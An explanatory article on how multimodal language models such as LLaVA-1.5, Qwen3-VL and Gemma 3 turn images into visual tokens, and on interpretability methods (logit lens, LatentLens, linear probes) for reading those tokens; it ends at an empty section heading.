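# How multimodal language models process images internally, and how their activations are tested

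## How an image enters a language model and what can be recorded

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and produces text. Given a photograph of a bedroom and the question "What is on the bed?", it writes an answer piece by piece, as a text-only model would. Papers call these models VLMs, LVLMs, MLLMs or LMMs, which mean much the same thing. Most of them have three parts. A vision encoder turns square patches of the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector, a small trained module, maps those vectors into the language model's input space. The language model then processes the vectors from the image and the vectors from the words with the same layers.

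A model could answer questions about images well while keeping images and words separate internally. To test whether it represents a dog in a photograph in the same way as the word "dog", researchers therefore examine its activations, the numbers the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. How the image enters the model strongly affects what researchers can learn from these numbers.

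### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 is the easiest model to follow. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which was built from public parts and data. Newer models have long outperformed it, but many experiments on visual tokens still use it.

Preprocessing crops the image to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 24 patches a side and 576 in all. The vision encoder is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors. Language has therefore already shaped the encoder's output before it reaches the language model. Inside the encoder, information can pass between any two patches, so a patch's vector may carry information from distant parts of the image.

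The encoder outputs 576 vectors, one per patch, and the connector converts each of them separately. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the first LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix $W$, with $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. In its 13-billion-parameter version, this network converts vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). In the 7-billion version, the converted vectors have 4,096 numbers. A visual token is a position in the language model's input that holds one of these converted vectors.

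The question takes a different route. A tokenizer splits it into word-pieces, and a table supplies one vector for each piece. The model's input is then simply the two lists end to end:

$$X = [p_1, \dots, p_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_M]$$

with $p$ for visual tokens and $e$ for the $M$ text tokens. A text token's starting vector must be a row of the table. A visual token's can lie anywhere in the space, and nothing in the construction makes it land near the vector of a fitting word.

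From here on the language model does the work. It makes up more than 95 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's parameters, as Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. It has 32 layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention step, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its feed-forward step. The running vector $h_i$ is called the residual stream. Layers add to it and don't overwrite it, so a researcher can compare the same position at layer 5 and layer 25 to see what changed.

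The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. From each position's vector it computes a query, a key and a value, and then

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product of position $i$'s query with position $j$'s key scores how strongly $i$ reads from $j$. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and position $i$ receives the values in those proportions. Each layer runs several such computations side by side, the attention heads. $M$ is the mask.

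After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final text position by an output matrix, which gives a score for every word-piece in the vocabulary. A softmax makes these into probabilities, the model picks a word-piece, appends it and runs again. In ordinary use nobody multiplies the vectors at visual positions by that matrix, and LLaVA's training never grades what they would predict. (Researchers do it anyway, under the name of the logit lens.)

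### What the question cannot change

A standard language model uses a causal mask, with $M_{ij} = 0$ when $j \le i$ and $M_{ij} = -\infty$ when $j > i$. A score of minus infinity becomes an attention weight of zero, so no position receives information from a later one.

When the image comes before the question, visual token 576 can attend only to positions 1 to 576 at layer 1. At layer 2 it attends to the same positions, whose vectors were computed only from positions 1 to 576. The same holds at every later layer, so text after the image cannot affect the activations at the visual positions. They are the same whether the user asks about the dog, the sky or nothing at all. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Beyond the Vocabulary* when they record visual tokens with no text prompt.

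This saves a lot of computing, since one recording of an image can be used for every question about it. It also constrains any explanation of how the model answers, because the activations at LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens can't depend on the user's question. The model has to select the relevant information later, at text positions that read from the visual ones.

However, visual tokens can attend to text that comes before the image, and Kitano and colleagues leave the effect of that text as an open question. Some models also drop the causal mask for part of the input. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a small Google model with full attention over the image and prompt, so the prompt can change the visual tokens, and activations recorded without a prompt would not match those in normal use.

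### Two other designs

Newer models such as Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, handle the early steps differently. Qwen3-VL accepts images at varying resolution, and its connector merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token, so the number of tokens depends on the image. Kitano and colleagues measured an average of 265 visual tokens per image over 740 photographs for the 8-billion-parameter version.

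Google's Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels. Its encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model then averages the grid down to 16 by 16 and passes the remaining 256 vectors through a linear projection. Each image token therefore represents 16 patches, and keeps fine detail from them only if the averaging preserves it.

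| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size in pixels | 336 × 336 | variable | 896 × 896 |
| Patches per visual token | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Visual tokens per image | 576 | 265 on average | 256 |
| Language-model layers | 32 | 36 | 34 |
| Numbers per vector | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,560 |
| A visual token can read | earlier visual tokens | earlier visual tokens | all tokens of its image |

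The last row matters because it determines which parts of the image each visual token can attend to. LLaVA-1.5 orders the visual tokens row by row, so inside the language model the top-left token cannot attend to any other part of the image, while the bottom-right token can attend to all of it. Gemma 3 removes the mask among the tokens of one image but keeps it for text (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). Its visual tokens still cannot attend to a question that comes after the image.

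Qwen3-VL also breaks the tidy update formula. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model takes vectors from three depths of the vision encoder, converts them with connectors of their own, and adds them at the visual positions in the first three language-model layers. For those layers the formula needs a fourth term:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l} + s_i^{l}$$

where $s_i^{l}$ comes straight from the encoder and is zero at text positions. A researcher who sees visual tokens change between layers 1 and 3 of this model can't credit the change to the language model alone.

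These token counts are design choices. Gemma 4, for example, lets the user choose a budget of from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, according to Google's *Vision understanding* documentation.

### Which parts learned from images

A visual token from the part of an image that shows a dog may resemble the model's representation of the word "dog". How surprising this is depends on whether the language model was ever trained on images.

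The clearest case is a language model that was never trained on images. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) paired each of three language models with each of three vision encoders and trained only the connector, using images with long captions. Because the language model stayed frozen, any resemblance between image and text representations must come from the connector fitting images into representations learned from text alone. The nine resulting models were worse at captioning than Qwen2-VL-7B, a fully trained model of similar size, averaging 6.0 on a ten-point scale against its 8.5.

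LLaVA-1.5 was trained in two stages. The first, on 558,000 image-text pairs, updated only the connector, so LLaVA-1.5 is sometimes mistaken for a model in which nothing else was trained. The second, on 665,000 instruction samples, also updated the language model, so its layers could have learned operations meant only for images. Qwen3-VL had much more of this joint training. After a connector-only stage, the Qwen team trained every parameter on about two trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Gemma 3 is a hybrid, because Google kept a ready-made vision encoder frozen but included images in the language model's pretraining.

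Some models learn from images and text together from the start, rather than building on a finished language model. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) study two of these, Chameleon and Emu3, which can also generate images. They note that earlier research had concentrated on fine-tuned models and models that only output text. The experiments on LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma fit that description, which limits what they can show about whether images and text share representations. A model that learned language first may come to represent images much as it represents words, but a model that learned both at once doesn't have to, and Serra and colleagues found that the representations of images and text were further apart in Chameleon and Emu3.

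This gap in coverage is becoming more of a problem. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still describes most models as built from separately trained parts, but *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists several recent models that include visual data in base training. One is Kimi K3, whose vision encoder was trained from scratch by next-token prediction.

### Making a recording

Recording activations requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers work on open models. They usually use a forward hook, a small function attached to a chosen layer that copies the layer's output as the model runs. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for 16 families of open models. The user specifies the model, images, prompt and layers. The tool then attaches the hooks, runs the model, stores each array of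 numbers in a database with its image, prompt and layer, and removes the hooks so they don't affect the next run.

The study by Kitano and colleagues shows the choices involved.

1. They chose images with known contents: 740 photographs from COCO, a public dataset in which people have outlined and named the objects. The set has ten images for each of 74 object categories.
2. They gave the models no text at all, which the causal mask permits.
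3. They ran each image through the model and saved the residual stream at every visual position after every layer.
4. They dropped the boundary tokens, the special markers that some models insert before and after an image.
5. They stacked the vectors from each layer into one matrix, with a row for every visual token. For LLaVA-1.5 this comes to 740 × 576 = 426,240 rows of 4,096 numbers, and all 32 layers together fill more than 100 gigabytes at two bytes a number.
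6. They traced each token back to its image region and gave it the label of the COCO object that covered most of that region, or "background" if there was none. They also noted the region's coordinates and, when they studied appearance, its average color.

Leaving the boundary tokens out of a recording is harmless in LLaVA but would be a serious mistake in Chameleon. Serra and colleagues found that most of the image information that reaches the text positions in Chameleon passes through the end-of-image token.

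The link from a visual token to an image region is also uncertain. Each token comes from a known patch, but the encoder can add information from every other patch. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested this on a blank canvas with several shapes. When the image tokens in a box around one shape were hidden from every text token at every layer, the model still named that shape's letter every time. When every image token closer to that shape than to any other was hidden, it still succeeded in 84.2 percent of cases, because the encoder had spread the content across the canvas. In pictures divided into panels, each shape's content stayed within its own panel's tokens. A label such as "this token shows the zebra" is therefore a good first guess, but its accuracy depends on the picture.

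In one experiment, Sheta and colleagues averaged the vectors over all input tokens, leaving a single vector per layer. That may be enough to detect something green in the input, but not to locate it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) instead examines the keys and values at visual positions, which the model stores for processing later tokens and which earlier studies had not examined.

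### Presence and use

A matrix with 426,240 rows is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units), that they take to stand for one property of the input. If $v$ is a vector of length one along the direction, the strength of the feature in an activation $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$. For a "dog" direction, the product should be large at tokens over the dog and small at tokens over the grass. Steering means adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ during a run, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$ for some number $\alpha$. Adding the "dog" direction should push the model toward dogs.

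The idea that a property has its own direction is a working assumption and may not hold for every property. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies it to image tokens with linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to predict a property from activations.

If a probe detects "dog" with 99 percent accuracy, the information is present in a form simple enough for the probe to extract, but the model may not use it. Raw pixels also contain the information that there is a dog, and a strong enough classifier could extract it, but nobody would conclude that pixels represent dogs. Researchers therefore prefer weak probes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the concern that a powerful probe may compute the answer rather than find it already represented. Even a weak probe can detect what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)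 calls "leftover" information, which some earlier step needed and no later step uses. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that a property is absent, since the property may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

A model's activations can contain information that the model fails to use. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that models often misread very simple drawings. Yet linear probes on the vision encoders of two small open models, trained on vectors from before and after the connector, solved a two-circle task and a task of counting line crossings with at least 99.47 percent accuracy. The information had therefore reached the language model's input, but the models failed to turn it into the right words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match objects across images much better when they have names for them, even when the activations contain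 enough information to match the unnamed ones. This limit isn't fixed, since fine-tuning on the task taught models to rely less on names.

To show that a model uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation while the model runs, or block other positions from attending to it (attention knockout), and see whether the answer changes. Interventions are also needed when comparing how a model processes images and words. If one direction picks out dogs in photographs and also the word "dog" in a sentence, the information is present in the same form in both, but recordings alone can't show whether later layers use it in the same way.

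## Reading visual tokens as words

A recording of visual tokens is a table of numbers. The quickest way to find out whether it holds anything like language is to look up the words whose vectors are most similar to each token's. If a token over a clock returns "clock", the vector for that part of the picture is close to one the model also uses for text. Researchers call these methods lenses. A lens needs no labeled examples. It takes one activation and returns a short list of words, which depends heavily on the vectors the researcher searches through.

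### Three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues describe the common lenses with a single scheme. Let $h$ be the activation of a visual token at some layer. The researcher picks a list of descriptions, gives each description $j$ a reference vector $r_j$, computes a score

$$s_j = f(h, r_j)$$

for each, and returns the descriptions with the highest scores. The lenses differ only in where the reference vectors come from and in the function $f$.

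Embedding lookup takes its reference vectors from the table that supplies the starting vectors of text tokens. The score is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The table is a natural place to look, because the connector's output enters the model at the same point as its rows. But the row for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money, since no layer has processed it yet.

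The logit lens uses the output matrix $W_U$ instead. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for text-only models. It computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h))$$

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model always applies before its output matrix. Each score is a dot product with one row of $W_U$. The result is the model's guess at the next word-piece if processing stopped at this layer. Researchers can also ask about a word they already have in mind. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) does this with the word's rank,

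$$\text{rank}(h, v) = 1 + \left|\{u : [W_U h]_u > [W_U h]_v\}\right|$$

or one plus the number of word-pieces that outscore $v$. A word with rank 3 in a vocabulary of 100,000 is a strong match, though a display of only the top word would miss it.

LatentLens (Krojer and colleagues) compares visual tokens with words in real sentences. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a public collection of annotated photographs, through the language model and stored each word's activations at eight layers. The word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" therefore has its own reference vectors, and LatentLens can return the whole phrase along with the word. It again scores matches by cosine similarity. It searches all the stored layers at once, so a visual token from layer 1 may match a word from layer 16. Building the index takes about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes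 per language model, and a search takes 29 milliseconds per image.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the three can disagree. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the vocabulary had only three words, and a visual token over a gilded clock face had the activation $h = (3, 4)$. The example skips the logit lens's rescaling step.

| Word | Input embedding | Cosine | Output row | Dot product | Word in a sentence | Cosine |
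|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clock | (0, 1) | 0.80 | (1, 1) | 7 | (1, 2) | **0.98** |
| tower | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (2, 1) | **10** | (2, 1) | 0.89 |
| gold | (1, 1) | **0.99** | (1, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

Embedding lookup returns "gold", the logit lens returns "tower" and LatentLens returns "clock". All three words relate to the patch, since gold is the clock's color and "tower" is a likely word after "clock". The softmax gives "tower" 95 percent and "clock" 5 percent, which makes the logit lens result look very certain. Dot products also favor long vectors. If the output row for "clock" were (2, 2), which points in the same direction as (1, 1), it would score 14 and the logit lens would return "clock" instead.

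### Object names in the late layers

Neo and colleagues gave early evidence that the logit lens works on visual tokens. They took 170 COCO photographs with a fairly large object, about half the width of the picture and a third of its height. For each photograph, they found the layer of LLaVA-1.5 where decoding worked best and measured the share of positions over the object whose top word-piece was the object's class name. This share averaged 23.7 percent, and the best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33, counting the input as a layer. The same procedure gave 6.5 percent over 253 photographs in Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from another family, where the best layers were also late.

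The result surprised Neo and colleagues even though these numbers look low, because LLaVA's training never scores the predictions at visual positions. The count also excludes many sensible readings because they aren't class names. Tokens over a patterned sweater decoded to "swe" and to "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and tokens over a child's face decoded to "look" and "gaz". Some tokens decoded to Chinese or Korean words.

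Other work found the same late onset. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The decoded words had little to do with their image patches in layers 5 to 18 but fitted them in layers 19 to 26. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, tokens over a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

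Jiang and colleagues also found that positions about to name an object attend strongly to the image in layers 5 to 18, where the logit lens returns mostly unrelated words. The visual tokens may well contain usable content in those layers, in a form that the output matrix doesn't fit. The model applies that matrix only to the last layer's output, so it is unlikely to suit every layer equally well. The logit lens results therefore don't establish that the language model spends its first twenty layers translating the picture into words.

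### What LatentLens found

Krojer and colleagues tested this by running all three lenses on the same tokens. They used 15 models, made up of their nine with frozen language models and six ready-made ones, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 100 image patches per model and layer. For each patch, they gave GPT-5 the lens's top five words and the image, with a red box around the token and its eight neighbors. GPT-5 could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what is in the box) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A token counted as "interpretable" if GPT-5 accepted at least one of the five words.

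To check GPT-5's judgments, the authors labeled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Lens | Interpretable tokens, all models and layers | Pattern in the nine frozen models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | 32% | 34–62% with OLMo, under 20% with Qwen2 |
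| Logit lens | 24% | under 25% in early layers, 60–80% in OLMo's late layers |
| LatentLens | 68% | mostly 60–85% at every layer |

In the last row, which uses better reference vectors, most tokens are readable from the moment they enter the language model, so much of the late onset of translation seems to come from the logit lens itself. Replacing the connector with a single matrix changed the score by only 0.2 points, so a linear map is enough to put image content near fitting words. The vision encoder doesn't need to have learned from text either, since tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, were about as readable as those from CLIP.

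Two side experiments help show how lenient the judge is. After only 800 training examples, when a connector has learned very little, 11.7 percent of tokens already counted as interpretable, which gives a rough idea of how often five words fit by luck. In the other experiment, the score fell from 72.3 percent to about 38 percent when a connector was trained only to identify whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, and the words that still passed were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A fair share of passing tokens could therefore be passing on very little evidence. I take the 68 percent to mean that most visual tokens lie closer to relevant words than to irrelevant ones, which is a much weaker claim than that each token names its patch.

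A visual token also has no single correct word. Retraining a connector with a different random seed left only 2.5 of the top five neighbors unchanged on average, though the replacements were close in meaning.

Neo's 23.7 percent and LatentLens's 68 percent measure different things, and it's a coincidence that the logit lens scored 24 percent in the later study. Neo and colleagues were strict about the word, accepting only the class name and only if it came first, but they made the test easier by looking only at positions over a large annotated object and only at the best layer for each image. Krojer and colleagues accepted any related word among five, but they sampled patches from anywhere in the image, including blank walls and sky, and averaged over all layers. The table above allows a fair comparison of the three lenses because the patches, layers and judge are the same for each.

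### Early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

Because LatentLens searches several layers of text at once, it also shows which layer the best matches come from. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input resemble text from much later layers, rather than text at the input. In OLMo-7B with the SigLIP encoder, most of the nearest neighbors of input-layer visual tokens came from layer 8. In Qwen2-7B with the same encoder, the nearest neighbors came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token came from. Krojer and colleagues call this jump the Mid-Layer Leap, and all six ready-made models showed some version of it.

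Their explanation is that a visual token already contains context when it enters the language model. A word starts with the same embedding in every sentence, and the first several layers have to determine which sense is meant. The vision encoder does comparable processing on the image before the language model starts. Consistent with this, the cosine similarity between a text token and its starting vector in the frozen models is often below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers.

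In these models, the vectors for visual tokens are often ten to a hundred times longer than those for text tokens, so adding a layer's output changes their direction less. This may explain part of the stability. Visual tokens were less stable in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model did learn from images. Their similarity to their starting vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers, and the leap was only to layer 4.

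A lens always returns the text closest to a visual token, even when the match is poor. At layer 16, the best matches for CLIP tokens in Llama 3 and Qwen2 had cosine similarities clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. The paper suggests that the lower cluster could be background regions with little to name.

### Reference vectors that match everything

In the original results, LatentLens did worse on larger models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged 33 to 35 percent, against 86 percent for Molmo-7B-D, and the authors left the reason to future work. In November 2026 they added a correction because they had found that a few reference vectors, which they call hub neighbors, were the nearest neighbors of most visual tokens regardless of the image's content.

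A shared offset is enough to produce a hub. Suppose two visual tokens, (10, 1) and (10, −1), carry all their content in the second number. The reference vector (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both, while the references that match their content, (1, 1) and (1, −1), reach at most 0.77. The hub (10, 0) is therefore the closest match for both tokens, although it gives no information about the content of either patch.

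The repair is to z-score each dimension $d$ before computing the cosine:

$$\tilde{h}_d = \frac{h_d - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the average and standard deviation of that dimension. The authors estimated them on held-out inputs, separately for visual tokens and text references. In the small example, subtracting the averages alone turns the tokens into (0, 1) and (0, −1). The hub then scores zero with both tokens, and each token matches the reference with the right sign. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a few widely varying dimensions from determining every match.

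With this change, the three models with the largest dips (the two above and Qwen2-VL-7B) stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent across all layers, so the apparent weakness of larger models came largely from the measurement. But z-scoring subtracts the image and text averages separately, which removes any overall displacement between the two sets of activations (the modality gap). A good match after z-scoring therefore shows that images and words are arranged similarly around their own centers, but those centers may still be far apart.

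### Next words, articles and commas

The model uses its output matrix to predict the next word, so at visual positions the logit lens sometimes returns a likely next word instead of a description of the image. Krojer and colleagues give an example from an image containing printed text. For a token where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which could follow "couch" but don't describe that part of the image well.

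One possible fix for this problem is the tuned lens, which learns a matrix and an offset for each layer to bring its decoded probabilities as close as possible to those of the last layer. Krojer and colleagues trained it on about 1.15 million visual tokens. The share of interpretable tokens rose from 7.1 to 8.9 percent in Llama 3 with SigLIP, but fell from 34.3 to 25.2 percent in OLMo with CLIP. These results would be expected if the last layer's predictions at visual positions are a poor target.

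In some models the late layers return hardly any content words. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, decoded image patches at layers 26 to 28 and got mostly commas, articles and prepositions. They then removed a component that visual tokens share with text. They computed the average $m$ of a set of caption vectors and the few directions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ along which those vectors vary most (a component analysis), and subtracted the visual token's part along those directions:

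$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((h - m) \cdot c_i\big)\, c_i$$

After the subtraction, a patch that had decoded to "by" gave "refrigerator", one that had decoded to "a" gave "doorway", and others gave "bench" and "deck".

The evidence for these readings is eleven patches from four images, so it's hard to say how often the method works. Saini and colleagues interpret them as a sign that training forces visual tokens too close to text, and that the statistics of language then outweigh the image. A more ordinary explanation is that articles and prepositions are among the most common next words in English, so a position that predicts the next word will tend to produce them, and subtracting the directions that most text shares will remove that tendency. Both accounts fit the eleven patches. The subtraction does affect what the model writes. On one captioning test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of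 captions mentioning an object that isn't there fell from 35.2 to 29.8 percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B also mentioned fewer absent objects, but it named slightly fewer of the real ones.

A newer lens uses some of the model's own attention heads to avoid the output matrix's bias toward predicting the next word. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, placed random English words on photographs and asked models to transcribe them. They scored each head by how much probability its output gave to the right word. Disabling the top-scoring 10 percent of heads left the models unable to do the task, while disabling the same number of random late-layer heads did less damage. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing with no text on it, the model wrote "feathers".

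To turn this into a lens, they added up the matrices that determine what each head passes on from a position it attends to:

$$L = \sum_{a} W_O^{(a)} W_V^{(a)}$$

The sum runs over the selected heads $a$, where $W_V$ produces a head's values and $W_O$ writes its output back to the residual stream. They then applied the logit lens to $Lh$ instead of $h$. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this returns fitting words from the input layer on, where the plain logit lens gives mostly noise. The new lens was on par with LatentLens for most models and 40.5 points better for LLaVA-NeXT-34B, using the same kind of judging as the LatentLens study. The real advantage for LLaVA-NeXT-34B is probably smaller, because the comparison dates from September 2026, before the z-scoring repair, and hub neighbors had affected that model.

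This result supports LatentLens's main finding with a different method, which doesn't use a corpus of captions but still finds words in visual tokens at the very start of the language model.

### What single words leave out

Reading a visual token as a list of words works well for objects such as "dog" but poorly for spatial relations such as "to the left of the dog". In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They tried to distinguish a model's correct answers about an image from its false ones by checking whether any visual token supports the answer. With the logit lens, they measured support as the highest probability assigned to the answer's words across all image patches and layers.

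The logit lens can confirm that a color is present in an image, but not which object it belongs to. If a model wrongly answers "green" when asked about the hair of a person in a green jacket, some patch will still decode to "green" because of the jacket, so the check will not catch the error.

Phukan and colleagues' alternative, ContextualLens, replaces the word's output row with the activations of the answer itself. It averages the middle-layer activations of the answer's tokens and takes the highest cosine similarity between that average and any visual token. They tested both methods on questions from a benchmark of model errors, with 250 test questions per category. The scores below are average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B, where 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every false one. The last method uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

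| Question about | Random | Logit lens | ContextualLens | Answer's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as color | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.911 | 0.839 |
| Comparing two objects | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.685 | 0.567 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.655 | 0.647 |
| Number of objects | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.889 | 0.956 |

The logit lens performs close to random on attributes, comparisons and relations. ContextualLens is clearly better on attributes and comparisons, but on relations it barely beats the model's own confidence. Counting is hard for both lenses, as one would expect, because no single image patch shows how many objects there are.

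These gains don't quite show that visual tokens contain the relations. The answer comes after the image, so its activations have drawn on the visual tokens through attention, and some of the similarity may come from what they copied. LatentLens avoids this problem by taking its references from captions that the model processed without an image, but its range of descriptions is narrower. Nouns made up about 45 to 50 percent of its matches, and words for shape and texture less than 1 percent each. LatentLens notes that Visual Genome's captions are mostly about objects, so this could reflect the corpus as much as the tokens.

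The logit lens also has trouble with words that are split into pieces. Some models split "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", and the logit lens can return only one of the three. LatentLens can rejoin the pieces because it has the sentence they came from. Phukan and colleagues suspect the same problem explains the logit lens's weak results on actions and printed text, where the answers are often several pieces long.

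### A readable token may not matter to the answer

A correct reading, like a successful probe, does not show whether the model uses the information. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that, with the logit lens, a word that ranks highest at layer 10 may be gone by the last layer, and the model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the list.

Neo and colleagues found that some background tokens in a photograph of apples decoded to numbers, as if they stored how many apples there were. When the researchers replaced those tokens with an average vector, the model's description stayed the same. The numbers also kept appearing at those positions, so they can't have come from the tokens' original content. The researchers suspect the numbers are a by-product of the language model's processing.

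Readability doesn't predict performance across models either. Visual tokens in Krojer's models with DINOv2 were about as readable as those in the others, but the DINOv2 models' captions scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 with CLIP or SigLIP. The authors tried zeroing out the more readable tokens and, separately, the less readable ones to see which hurt captions more. Some language models behaved strangely, and the authors judged the results too preliminary to publish. When a reviewer asked how anyone could know that the words influence the model's behavior, they replied that, in short, they don't know.

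Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that the content a lens reads from visual tokens can affect a model's output. They used their lens to edit the visual tokens in Qwen3-VL-2B, subtracting the vector for one concept and adding another within the subspace that the transcribing heads read. Given a photograph of an ant, the model then described "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". The directions that the lens reads can therefore change how this model describes an image, at least when researchers deliberately edit the activations along them.

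## Finding visual properties with linear probes and component analysis

Lenses return only words, which describe properties such as position or depth poorly. Researchers commonly look for these properties directly in two ways. They can name a property in advance and train a classifier, called a linear probe, to detect it. They can also use independent component analysis to find directions in the activations, then look at image regions to work out what each direction represents.

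### Training a probe

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) uses a typical method to study why models raise false alarms about workers being struck by construction machines.

1. Collect images with labels. For the simplest probes, the labels recorded whether a worker or an excavator was present, on 194 images.
2. Run each image through the model, record the activations at one layer and average them over all $T$ positions: $\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$.
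3. Rescale each number in $\bar{h}$ by its average and spread over the training images, which gives $\tilde{h}$.
4. Fit a logistic regression, $p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h} + c)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $c$ to make the correct labels probable, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Measure accuracy on images left out of training, and repeat for every layer.

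With more than two classes, the probe has separate weights for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For the relation between worker and machine, the study used paired images and put both images of each pair in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe could score well by recognizing a scene from training.

The averaging in step 2 works for a question like "Is there an excavator?", but it discards most information about where things are. Other studies average over one object's tokens, or use the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

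### What a high score can mean

In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found cases where a model chose correctly between "left" and "right" but switched to "behind" when that was added as a third option. For each of seven models, they trained a probe on the activation at the last prompt position, using 800 correctly answered examples. They tested the probes on 7,443 wrong answers from other scenes. At the best layer, the probes recovered the true relation 99.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

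When Ma and colleagues shuffled the training labels, new probes still fitted them with 99.1 percent accuracy but got only 24.5 percent right on the held-out scenes. An activation has so many numbers that a linear classifier can fit 800 arbitrary labels, so training accuracy is not evidence of what the activations encode. Almost any probe would pass this control, because no method can predict random labels for new images. Passing shows that memorized labels don't explain the score on the real labels, but the probe could still have learned to compute the relation from activations that hold only the objects' positions.

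Ma and colleagues also replaced every picture with a blank one and retrained the probes, and accuracy fell to 13.7 percent. The information had therefore come from the picture and not from the wording of the question. (The score is below chance because the test set contained only errors, and the blank-image probes leaned toward the same wrong option.)

*CueClash* (2026), a study of 3-D relations, compares a probe on the model's activations at the answer position with a baseline that receives only measurements of the picture. The baseline can also learn the relation, so the probe's success is weak evidence that the model has worked out anything beyond the picture's layout.

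Holding out whole categories of objects from training also helps. A probe for "nearer" might learn only that cups usually stand in front of cupboards, and it would still do well on new photographs of both. *SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested its probes on objects that never appeared in the training set.

### Image classes in LLaVA-NeXT, and edits to them

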